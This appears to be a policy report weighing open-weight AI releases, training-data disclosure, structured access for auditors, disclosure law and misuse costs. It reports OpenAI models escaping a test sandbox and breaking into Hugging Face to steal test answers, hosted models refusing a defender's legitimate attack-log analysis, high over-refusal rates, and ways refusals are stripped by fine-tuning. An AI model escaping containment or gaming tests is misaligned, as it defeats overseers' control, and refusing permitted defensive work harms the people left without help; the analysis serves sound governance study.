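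Changes in disclosure within a family of models are more informative. Meta's first report, *LLaMA* (2023), stressed that the company had used only publicly available data, and it named the sources and their proportions. Meta never again gave an equivalent list of sources. By Islam and Zaman's count, the first Llama met 10 of the 24 requirements, Llama 2 met 6 and Llama 3.1 met 8. Alibaba's Qwen models went from 5 to 3 and back to 5. Across the industry, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the least transparent areas. The 2025 edition added new requirements and new companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

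Developers withhold components more often than they explain why. The clearest explanation is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons to withhold details of the dataset, the training method and the model's size. OpenAI did not say how much weight each reason carried. It planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing both reasons against the scientific value of openness.

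OpenAI did not explain why its account of the gpt-oss data was so brief. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, offered a reason in Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025), saying that companies releasing open-weight models "minimize the IP leak" while still sharing something useful. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) also doesn't explain why the company kept its dataset private. It says that the text came from public sources and not from Meta's own products, and that Meta tried to remove sites with a lot of personal information. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gave outside scrutiny as a reason for publishing the weights.

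| Stated reason for withholding training data | Models |
|---|---|
| Safety | GPT-4 |
| Competition | GPT-4 |
| Copyright | None |
| No reason given where the developer describes the data | gpt-oss, Llama 2 |
| Not established | Qwen, GLM |

The last row needs careful reading because Islam and Zaman recorded what Qwen's developer disclosed, not its motives, and did not include GLM. Z.ai has given safety reasons for delaying the GLM-5.3 weights, but those reasons do not explain why it withholds the training data.

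Safety is a stated reason for only one of these five models, alongside competition, and OpenAI did not publish that model's weights. The table contains no documented case of a developer publishing weights and citing safety as a reason for withholding the data.

A developer that doesn't cite safety when it withholds training data or code may still have done so partly for that reason. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies often call such information proprietary, or say that sharing it would hurt their market position and endanger society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts intellectual property, competition and model security as legitimate reasons for withholding information, but warns that secrecy can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

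Copyright probably matters more than its empty row suggests, since a company has little to gain from announcing that its data might get it sued. A published dataset gives a copyright holder proof that a developer used their work. Zingg and colleagues say the risk of lawsuits has already led developers to publish less data. They also note that Nvidia withholds some of the data for its otherwise open Nemotron 3 models because it has no right to redistribute it.

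Withholding training data could hinder misuse even if a company does it purely for profit. But because developers have commercial and legal reasons to withhold data, the fact that most of them do is poor evidence that they consider releasing it dangerous.

### What the position depends on

Staged release can reduce misuse only if defenders make good use of the delay before misusers can get a comparable model elsewhere. Hosted access must also be good enough for defenders to do that work. Finally, the developer must be willing to stop before the next stage, which is hard to judge because neither Thinking Machines nor Tse and colleagues have set a measurable condition for moving from one stage to the next.

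Withholding training data and code reduces misuse only if there are people who want to do harm, can pay for a full training run, and cannot find a good enough recipe elsewhere. The last condition is becoming harder to meet. Two students rebuilt a close substitute for GPT-2's dataset from a short description, and the complete data and code for Olmo 3 are already public. Another developer's secrecy helps only to the extent that its recipe is better than those already available.

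For the case to hold, withholding data and code must also reduce scrutiny only slightly. Zingg and colleagues give this some support by arguing that even a fully open release does not let users confirm that the published weights came from the published data. Even someone who could afford to repeat the training would almost certainly get different weights. But they also list checks that outsiders can make only with the data or code, such as searching the training text for leaked test questions.

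## The case for publishing data and code with the weights

Some developers publish everything they legally can. EleutherAI did so with Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI with Olmo. Apertus, a project of the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, has done the same since September 2025. The case for following them has four steps:

1. Anyone with a model's weights can run it and strip out its refusals.
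2. The training data and code add little to this, because building another model with them takes enormous computing power.
3. People who want to explain a model's behaviour, check its developer's claims or rebuild it need the data and code.
4. Withholding the data and code therefore costs scrutiny and prevents little misuse.

### What misusers and examiners each need

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write in *Apertus 1.5* that further training can remove any safeguard that depends on teaching a model to refuse, so developers must judge a model by what it could do without such safeguards. For each candidate model, they gave outside evaluators access to a copy with the refusals removed. They removed them by suppressing the internal pattern that triggers refusals, which doesn't require the training data.

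Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even if the model was built to resist it, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Building a model from published data and code costs far more. The Apertus team used about 2 million chip-hours on a national supercomputer just to turn its earlier models into version 1.5.

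For the third step, Xu and colleagues describe five things a developer can open: weights, data, code, recipes and values. They publish a checkpoint from each stage of post-training, so outsiders can see where a behaviour came from. On one test of borderline requests, for example, the smaller model refused 3.6% after the first stage and 81.5% at the end. Most of the increase came from training on pairs of better and worse answers. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the final figure overstates how often the model refuses unnecessarily. With only the final weights, an outsider could see that the model was very cautious but would have to guess which stage of training made it so.

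"Values" here means the published Apertus charter, which sets out the principles the model should follow. Most developers keep their equivalent private, so users can see what a model does but not what its developer intended. Someone who disagrees with a principle in the Apertus charter can find the training stage that introduced it, change that stage and retrain the model.

Other supporters stress the value of openness to research. *Instella* (2025), the report on a fully open model with 3 billion weights, argues that undisclosed data makes it hard to study how the mix of data affects performance. EleutherAI designed Pythia for such studies, training models of different sizes on the same data in the same order so that researchers could compare them at the same point in training. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, one of whom works at EleutherAI, argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to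 Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that many experiments support valid conclusions only if researchers have information that is unavailable for closed models. But they compare closed models with open-weight ones, so their argument supports publishing weights more directly than publishing data.

The Apertus team does withhold one thing, the criteria its staff used to test by hand whether the models would help with tasks such as making weapons. It has not published them because they could help someone with harmful aims, but it offers a report of the review on request. So even a fully open developer weighs how much each component would help misusers against how much it would help examiners.

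### Openness about safety methods

Casper and colleagues, who include researchers from universities and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that a science of open-weight risk depends on openness about "research, methods, and evaluations – not just weights". They took ten organisations whose models people download most, and read the documents for each one's most popular release of 2025. They looked for five kinds of safeguard:

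| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data with safety in mind | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist later tampering | 0 |
| Testing how dangerous the model becomes after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 |

Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it. In that case, outsiders cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, and other developers cannot learn from what worked.

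Data filtering is harder to study when developers withhold details about their training data. Some studies found that removing hazardous biology from the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of it, while another found that a version of filtering did not work for gpt-oss. The difference may lie in how each team filtered, but researchers struggle to find out because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing the filtering used.

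This is a strong argument for detailed reporting, but a weaker one for publishing whole datasets. A developer could supply both missing figures in a technical report and still keep its data private. Casper and colleagues also consider staged release a useful safeguard, so their position is compatible with delaying the weights.

### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative argues from the freedom to modify a system rather than from safety. Open source software must include source code in the form a programmer would prefer to work with, and the Initiative based its requirements for AI on the same rule. Its definition also covers the phrase "open source weights", so a developer cannot meet it by applying the term only to the weights.

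It sorts training data into four classes:

| Class of data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | Share it |
| Public: anyone may inspect it while it stays online | Say exactly where to find it |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Say exactly where to get it |
| Unshareable, such as personal information | Describe it in detail |

Volunteers applied the definition to existing models. Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both.

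Critics accuse developers of "open-washing" when they call weights-only models open source. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes this as claiming the reputation or legal benefits of openness without supplying what would make the model open source. Open source includes the freedom to study how a system works, and on this view nobody can properly study a language model without knowing about its data and training. In Capacity's *Show Your Training Data*, Dobrin, an investor and former technology executive, said that anything a company offers to the open-source community "should be fully open-source".

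Meta rejected the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI when it came out in October 2024. It argued that no single definition exists and that the older definitions for software do not fit today's models. The second point has some force, because the Open Source Initiative itself says that training data is not equivalent to source code. Its volunteers judged the code for training and data processing more important than the data for modifying a model. The Initiative also refused to require the release of all training data, because it thought this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software group, wants all training data released, at least for programming assistants.

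But Meta's reply is about the label "open source", and even if that label is fair, it doesn't help an outsider check a claim about Llama's training data. The Open Source Initiative treats safety as a separate issue, so its definition supports the third step of the argument and has no bearing on the first two.

### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published in July, provides a form for the summary. Models that first reached the EU market on or after 2 August 2025 need a summary immediately, while older models have until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines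 on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, has the later deadline.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

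Under EU rules, developers of open-source models can be exempt from some duties, mainly the technical documentation that other developers must keep for the authorities and for companies building on the model. They must still publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model qualifies for the exemption if it has a free and open-source licence, is available at no charge, and has public weights, architecture and information about use. Models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk do not qualify.

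Training data and training code are not on that list. A weights-only release under a suitable licence can therefore count as open source in EU law but fail the Open Source Initiative's test. The open-washing charge has some substance, since the label brings a legal benefit. The benefit is modest, though, because developers must still publish the training-data summary, from which the public learns most about the data.

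California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data, with no general exemption for open models. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), the law applies to generative AI released to Californians since the start of 2022, including models that someone has substantially changed by fine-tuning. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law exempts only certain security, aviation and national defence systems.

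xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law three days before it took effect on 1 January 2026. In March, a judge refused to block it while the case continued. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal of that decision on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force.

Neither law requires a developer to publish its dataset or code. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok was trained on a particular drawing. The California summary might name a likely source and the period of collection, but the illustrator could search for the drawing itself only if the dataset were fully open.

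### Copyright, private data and rivals

That same search is a risk for the developer. In September 2026, magazine publishers suing Meta complained that it had identified only nine issues, from a 17-year span, as training material. The judge said that such a low number "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. If Meta had published the dataset, the publishers could have counted the issues themselves.

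Developers also cannot tell how large the legal risk is. A California judge held that Meta's training on the work of 13 bestselling authors was fair use, but the authors have asked to appeal and say other rulings conflict with the decision, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The Open Source Initiative notes that laws that allow training on data often restrict resharing it, so even a final win for Meta might not protect a developer that publishes its training data.

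The Apertus project reduces the exposure by using only openly available data and excluding material under restrictive licences. It also removes pages from older web crawls if the site's owner has since opted out. For other people's datasets, it lists the version used and directs users to the original provider. This avoids republishing the material, but the audit trail then depends on the provider keeping the data online.

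Private information is harder to handle. The Apertus team strips personal details from the training text and trains in a way that discourages the model from memorising passages word for word. The second measure limits only what the model can reveal, since anyone can still read the dataset, including any personal details the first measure missed. The project accepts data-protection requests, but these don't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

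xAI makes the objection about rivals most clearly in its lawsuit, where it says training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that even a partial list of sources would show competitors what to collect. California's legislators weakened the bill in response to the concern about competitors, replacing a description of each dataset with a "high-level summary", as the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains.

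Apertus is partly meant to help others build models. Xu and colleagues want institutions that could never train such a model from scratch to be able to adapt it.

At present, even a malicious group with enough computing power to use published training data and code would gain little from them, because fully open models trail the best weights-only models. If a fully open developer caught up, its data and code would be much more useful to such a group, and the second step of the argument would be weaker.

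Apertus would also lose what its developers call its main defence, the limited ability of its models. That defence is already uneven, since the larger Apertus model scored 56.7% on a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.3 at 57.1%.

If the weights alone give a misuser nearly everything they need, a developer with a dangerous model has good reason not to publish the weights at all, and publishing the data and code does not change that. Casper and colleagues support openness but expect that some models could enable serious misuse if their weights were public, even with safeguards.

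## The case for keeping dangerous weights back and giving chosen outsiders deep access

If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing its weights without its training data would still make the dangerous part public. Some writers on AI governance therefore want developers to keep the weights of such models private and let selected outsiders examine the models closely under supervision. Their argument covers only the most capable models, and most of these writers see large benefits in publishing the rest.

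### Why withholding one component rarely works

A model is both information people can copy and a tool they can use. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that a developer cannot publish just enough of the information to allow only good uses. People end up knowing either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it however they like. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive replies. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use all of it. Shevlane sees the same fault in the staged release of GPT-2, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news.

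Under structured access, people can use a model without getting the information they would need to rebuild it. The developer controls who may use the model and for what, and stops users from getting around those controls by modifying or reproducing it. Withholding training data and code helps prevent reproduction while the weights are also private, but protects much less once the weights are public.

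Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, also treat the weights as decisive. (A foundation model is a general model that people adapt to many tasks.) One reason is that training a model costs far more than running it. They estimate the cost of training the largest Llama 2 model at $1.7–3.4 million and the cost of running it at about $4 an hour.

They also doubt that publication improves the safety of models as much as it improves the safety of ordinary software. When someone finds a bug in open-source software, a patch usually fixes it completely and often reaches users automatically. Flaws in a model are harder to understand, and fixes tend to be partial. People with downloaded copies may also refuse an update that removes a capability they want.

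In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They compare such weights to a bioweapon "cookbook" that anyone could exploit indefinitely once it was public. They may worry more about publication than about theft by a rival superpower, because they think terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make bioweapons. Verified virologists could still use the hazardous abilities of a hosted model. Governments would test its safeguards, since much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. Officials would learn from these tests, but the public might learn very little.

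Someone must decide which models are too dangerous to publish. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. They want developers to assess, before release, what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Outsiders who cannot examine the model have to trust that assessment, so the case for withholding weights depends heavily on how well the substitute for public scrutiny works.

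### What each level of access makes possible

In most outside audits of leading closed models up to early 2024, the auditors could only send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out what auditors could do with more:

| Level of access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's prompts | Standard tests; attacks written by hand, found by trial and error, or developed on other models |
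| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Freedom to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy its weights | Attacks that use the model's internal calculations; study of how it works inside; fine-tuning |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same techniques, and copying the model |
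| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing flaws to data or methods; judging the developer's precautions; choosing better tests |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations and report that none showed the problem. With access to the model's internal states, the auditor can also train a simple program to predict the user's politics from those states. If the program fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics, which is better evidence that it won't pander than the conversations alone. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still developing.

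In their scheme, full white-box access differs from de facto white-box access only in allowing the model to be copied. A developer could therefore, in principle, keep the weights and still allow every kind of test that requires them. Neither kind of access includes the training data or code. A weights-only release gives everyone white-box access but little outside-the-box access, while a good access programme could give a few people both.

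*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more cautious view of deep access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that such access carries fewer risks and tests the system as it would behave in practice. This is reasonable for a model that will stay on its developer's servers, where most users will only send it prompts. The argument is weaker when the developer is deciding whether to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model.

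### Examining a model without taking a copy

Hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines recommends for vetted defenders, would also let an auditor look for harmful abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. But Seger and colleagues warn that developers may restrict the content or amount of fine-tuning, partly to protect their commercial interests. Such limits could keep an auditor from learning how dangerous the model can become.

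Shevlane suggests that a researcher who wants to study a model's internal states could send the developer an analysis program. The developer would run it on the private model and return only the results. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock dataset, use them to build tests, and then submit the tests to be run on the real model and dataset. Auditors could also work with the weights on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear sites.

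Casper and colleagues use financial auditing as a model for handling confidential data and documents. Auditors sign confidentiality clauses, agree on the terms of each engagement in advance, and face legal penalties for conflicts of interest. A developer could apply similar terms to people who inspect its training data.

A developer could also answer questions about the data without showing it to anyone. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, mention letting researchers make a limited number of queries to check whether a given piece of text is in the dataset. An author could check for a passage from a book, and a tester for leaked exam questions. These queries would not help anyone find problems they had not thought to search for.

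Casper and colleagues call designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface for this kind of access an open research problem. They also want a process for settling disputes over which requests a developer may refuse, because some requests that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

### What researchers ask for

Bucknall and Trager studied how limited access affects safety research. They interviewed 12 researchers and collected 66 papers published since 2020, starting with papers from five AI labs and adding others that cited them.

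Of the 66 papers, 32 used models from the researchers' own organisation, 22 used models that anyone could download, only 6 relied on a hosted model, and the other 6 used a mixture. Among the 18 academic papers, 10 used downloadable models and 1 used an internal model. None of the 25 papers on models' inner workings relied on hosted access alone. The sample probably overstates the share of in-house work, because it began with the labs' own papers. Still, hosted access in 2023 was clearly no substitute for the weights in this kind of research.

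Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided which projects they pursued. Eight complained about missing information. One could not tell, without the training data, whether a worrying behaviour had come directly from that data or had spread from something else the model had learned. Bucknall and Trager also cite an author who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human ratings. The author later learned that this assumption was false, so the explanation had no basis.

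They recommend a special research interface that would give trusted researchers:

- information about the model, including its size, fine-tuning and pretraining data
- the probabilities behind each output, and a choice of methods for picking the next word
- continued access to old versions, so that others can repeat an experiment
- fine-tuning, with details of how the developer carries it out
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

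The interviewees found ordinary hosted access sufficient for many tests of behaviour, although the cost could be a problem for academics. Research on models' inner workings required much deeper access. Several researchers also needed the largest models, because the downloadable models of 2023 lacked the abilities they wanted to study.

### Who chooses the examiners

A developer that controls access can choose examiners who are unlikely to embarrass it. Seger and colleagues, who favour access programmes, warn about "friendly" auditors and about developers capturing the process. Casper and colleagues add that a thorough audit can expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or make it liable. Developers therefore have strong reasons to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it.

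Several proposals would take some of this choice away from the developer. Stanford's report on foundation models proposed an independent release board. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that a trusted, neutral third party could decide which uses to permit. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create a research access programme with an independent mediator, and that developers adopt "safe harbour" policies, which protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

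An independent body could choose examiners more fairly, but without legal powers it could review only the models that developers agreed to submit. Shevlane thinks governments could require a minimum level of outside access. Seger and colleagues would go further and consider compulsory audits for large and potentially dangerous models. Auditors would publish their reports or share them with a government overseer, and developers would have to respond.

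A related complaint is that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets people use it freely without giving them a say in how others use it. He thinks democratic control would require public rules about access, which a company cannot enforce once it has released the weights. This answers the complaint only if governments or independent bodies set those rules, since the developer decides who gets access until they do.

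### When closed models refused to help a defender

In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It uploaded a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

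Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With it, the company reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days it would normally have expected, and kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive material in-house. It advises other defenders to prepare, before an attack, a capable model they can run themselves, but says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

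Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while it was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this harm, though it was an accident in OpenAI's testing and not misuse by an outsider.

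OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets members use OpenAI's models without the restrictive safety filters, as Martin reported for Recorded Future News. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with strict safeguards for new anonymous accounts and looser ones for verified customers. This could stop models from refusing requests from defenders who get approval before an emergency. Defenders would still have to send sensitive evidence to an outside company, and if Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models, it would have sent that evidence to the company whose models attacked it.

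The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from open weights. It provides little evidence about the value of publishing training data, which Hugging Face did not need. The argument for withholding dangerous weights applies only to models above some threshold of danger, so it would not necessarily have kept GLM-5.2 private. But if future models crossed that threshold and their weights were withheld, defenders would have to use weaker open models or depend on a provider's approval.

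### How many outsiders get in, and what they may publish

Trusted access for defenders is different from access for auditors. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders. Hugging Face can now use OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions, but this does not entitle it to inspect their weights or training data. Nor can the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software inspect that model's weights or training data on that basis. Counting such users as auditors would greatly exaggerate how much outside scrutiny closed models get.

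Evidence about outside examiners comes mostly from individual cases, not an overall count. In early 2026, outside evaluators still typically worked with limited access, technical information and time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give evaluators appropriate access, but the code does not define what that means in practice. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns of a growing gap between what a lab's employees can use and what outside safety researchers and auditors can.

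Some programmes are open to more people, but they offer less access to the model. An early OpenAI trial that rewarded members of the public for reporting safety problems in ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions. According to Seger and colleagues, these seemed to reveal little that OpenAI's internal testers hadn't already found. Since the participants could only use the chatbot, the trial doesn't show how much a large group could find with the weights.

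After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. OpenAI said in July 2026 that they would jointly publish their findings, the scope of their work and the terms of their engagement. This arrangement is more open than the one OpenAI had in 2019 with its GPT-2 partners, who needed its written approval to publish. The announcement did not say whether OpenAI could edit or delay the findings, or whether METR and Redwood could examine the models' weights.

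## What a misuser needs from a release

Withholding training data and code can reduce misuse only if misusers would have used them, and most would not. Someone who wants to write fraudulent messages, make fake sexual images or break into a computer needs a working model, which means the weights and a program to run them. Such programs are easy to get. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists five public ones that can run Inkling, the company's model with 975 billion weights. Training data and code matter for a few other harms, mainly those that come from the data itself, and for organisations that can afford to train their own model.

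### Four kinds of misuse

Fraud and propaganda require the least from a release. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, describes how attackers can use language models to write phishing emails in bulk and tailor them with public or stolen information about each victim. That information makes the emails convincing, and it would be hard to find in a training set of several trillion tokens. The misuser may not have to remove the model's refusals, since a fraudster's request for a polite payment reminder looks the same as a legitimate one. Open weights do offer a fraudster some advantages over a hosted model, because no provider can cut off access and, as Tse and colleagues point out, users can strip out any mechanism that labels the output as machine-written. Neither advantage depends on the training data. De Gregorio's analysis covers both weights-only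 and fully open releases, because the developer loses control once the weights are public.

To make fake sexual images of a real person, offenders usually fine-tune an open-weight image model on pictures of that person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that this takes only a few pictures and a consumer-grade computer. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that offenders who target children do the same. Fine-tuning produces a small file that people with no technical skill can use. Partly for that reason, Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added considerable risk here, even though people had long made such images with Photoshop. The offender supplies the pictures and needs only the weights from the developer. The base model's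 training data affects what it can depict, so developers have reason to choose that data carefully, but keeping it secret after training does not limit what the model can depict.

A cyberattacker needs a model that can run commands, read the results and try again. A separate program wrapped around the model makes this possible, and it has little to do with the training code. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, because they knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded and assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. That judgement is now out of date, since Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in April 2026, and open models have usually caught up with closed ones within about a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also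 be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models that would be harder to find by working on the closed models alone.

Biological harm depends on expert knowledge, laboratory skill and materials, and a model can supply only some of the first two. If the developer has kept dangerous biology out of the training data, a misuser may be able to add it back while using the model. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained without such text could still answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant paper or textbook. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of language, filtered out dangerous pathogens before training. But Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model, where common techniques can recover it. In both cases, the misuser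 works from the weights and material available elsewhere.

### The cost of changing a model and of making one

Once the weights are public, safety training is the main remaining obstacle to misuse, and it is weak. Even fine-tuning methods designed to make safety training harder to remove fail within minutes, after a few dozen training examples, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attack them, the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. If a developer supplies a separate filter with the weights, users can choose not to run it.

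A rule of thumb shows how much cheaper it is to change a model than to make one. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token: two to make each prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. In other words:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The table applies this to a model with 70 billion weights. Its last two columns are based on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3.

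| Task | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | $8.8 million |
| Further training on a large body of new text | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10^21 | 2,900 | $5,800 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2 × 10^18 | 2.9 | $6 |

Pretraining therefore takes 1.5 million times as much computation as fine-tuning. The size of the model cancels out, so the ratio is 15 trillion tokens divided by 10 million. The gap is wider for some newer models. Inkling's developers trained it on 45 trillion tokens (Willison 2026, *Inkling*), and it uses 41 billion of its weights for each token. Its training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, counting only those active weights, which is 4.5 million times as many as fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take.

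These figures exclude the costs of staff, failed attempts, assembling the data and running the finished model. The cost of running the model can be a bigger obstacle than fine-tuning it. Even a compressed copy of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory, which means four to eight of Nvidia's expensive data-centre chips.

When a developer withholds data and code, someone who wants to train a model from scratch must find other data and work out a recipe, in addition to paying the same price for chips. Someone who fine-tunes the published weights avoids this expense and needs only a small dataset suited to their purpose. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that dataset would be to get. It seems fairly easy to get for removing refusals, since Tse and colleagues report that attackers do not have to collect the examples themselves.

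Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four groups:

| Group | What it can do with published weights | What the training data and code would add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model and use ready-made ways around its safeguards | Almost nothing |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune and edit models on one machine | Little, since they cannot afford a full training run |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build tools around it | Some guidance, but still no means of repeating the training |
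| Well-resourced organisations | Do roughly what the original developer can | A recipe to copy or improve |

The last column is an inference from the costs above. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because it takes computing power and expertise. But a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it for ordinary users, so only one group has to remove them. That group does not need the original training data.

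*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) also treats the public release of weights as the critical boundary. Zhang proposes that developers describe a possible attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing a model. The training code could make up for a lack of technical skill, but only for an attacker with enough money to use it.

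### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to measure what a capable attacker could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

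They first retrained the model to stop refusing. It then complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. For biology, they also gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions, some from public datasets and some that OpenAI had compiled with outside experts. They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

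| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Diagnosing failures in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
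| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek |

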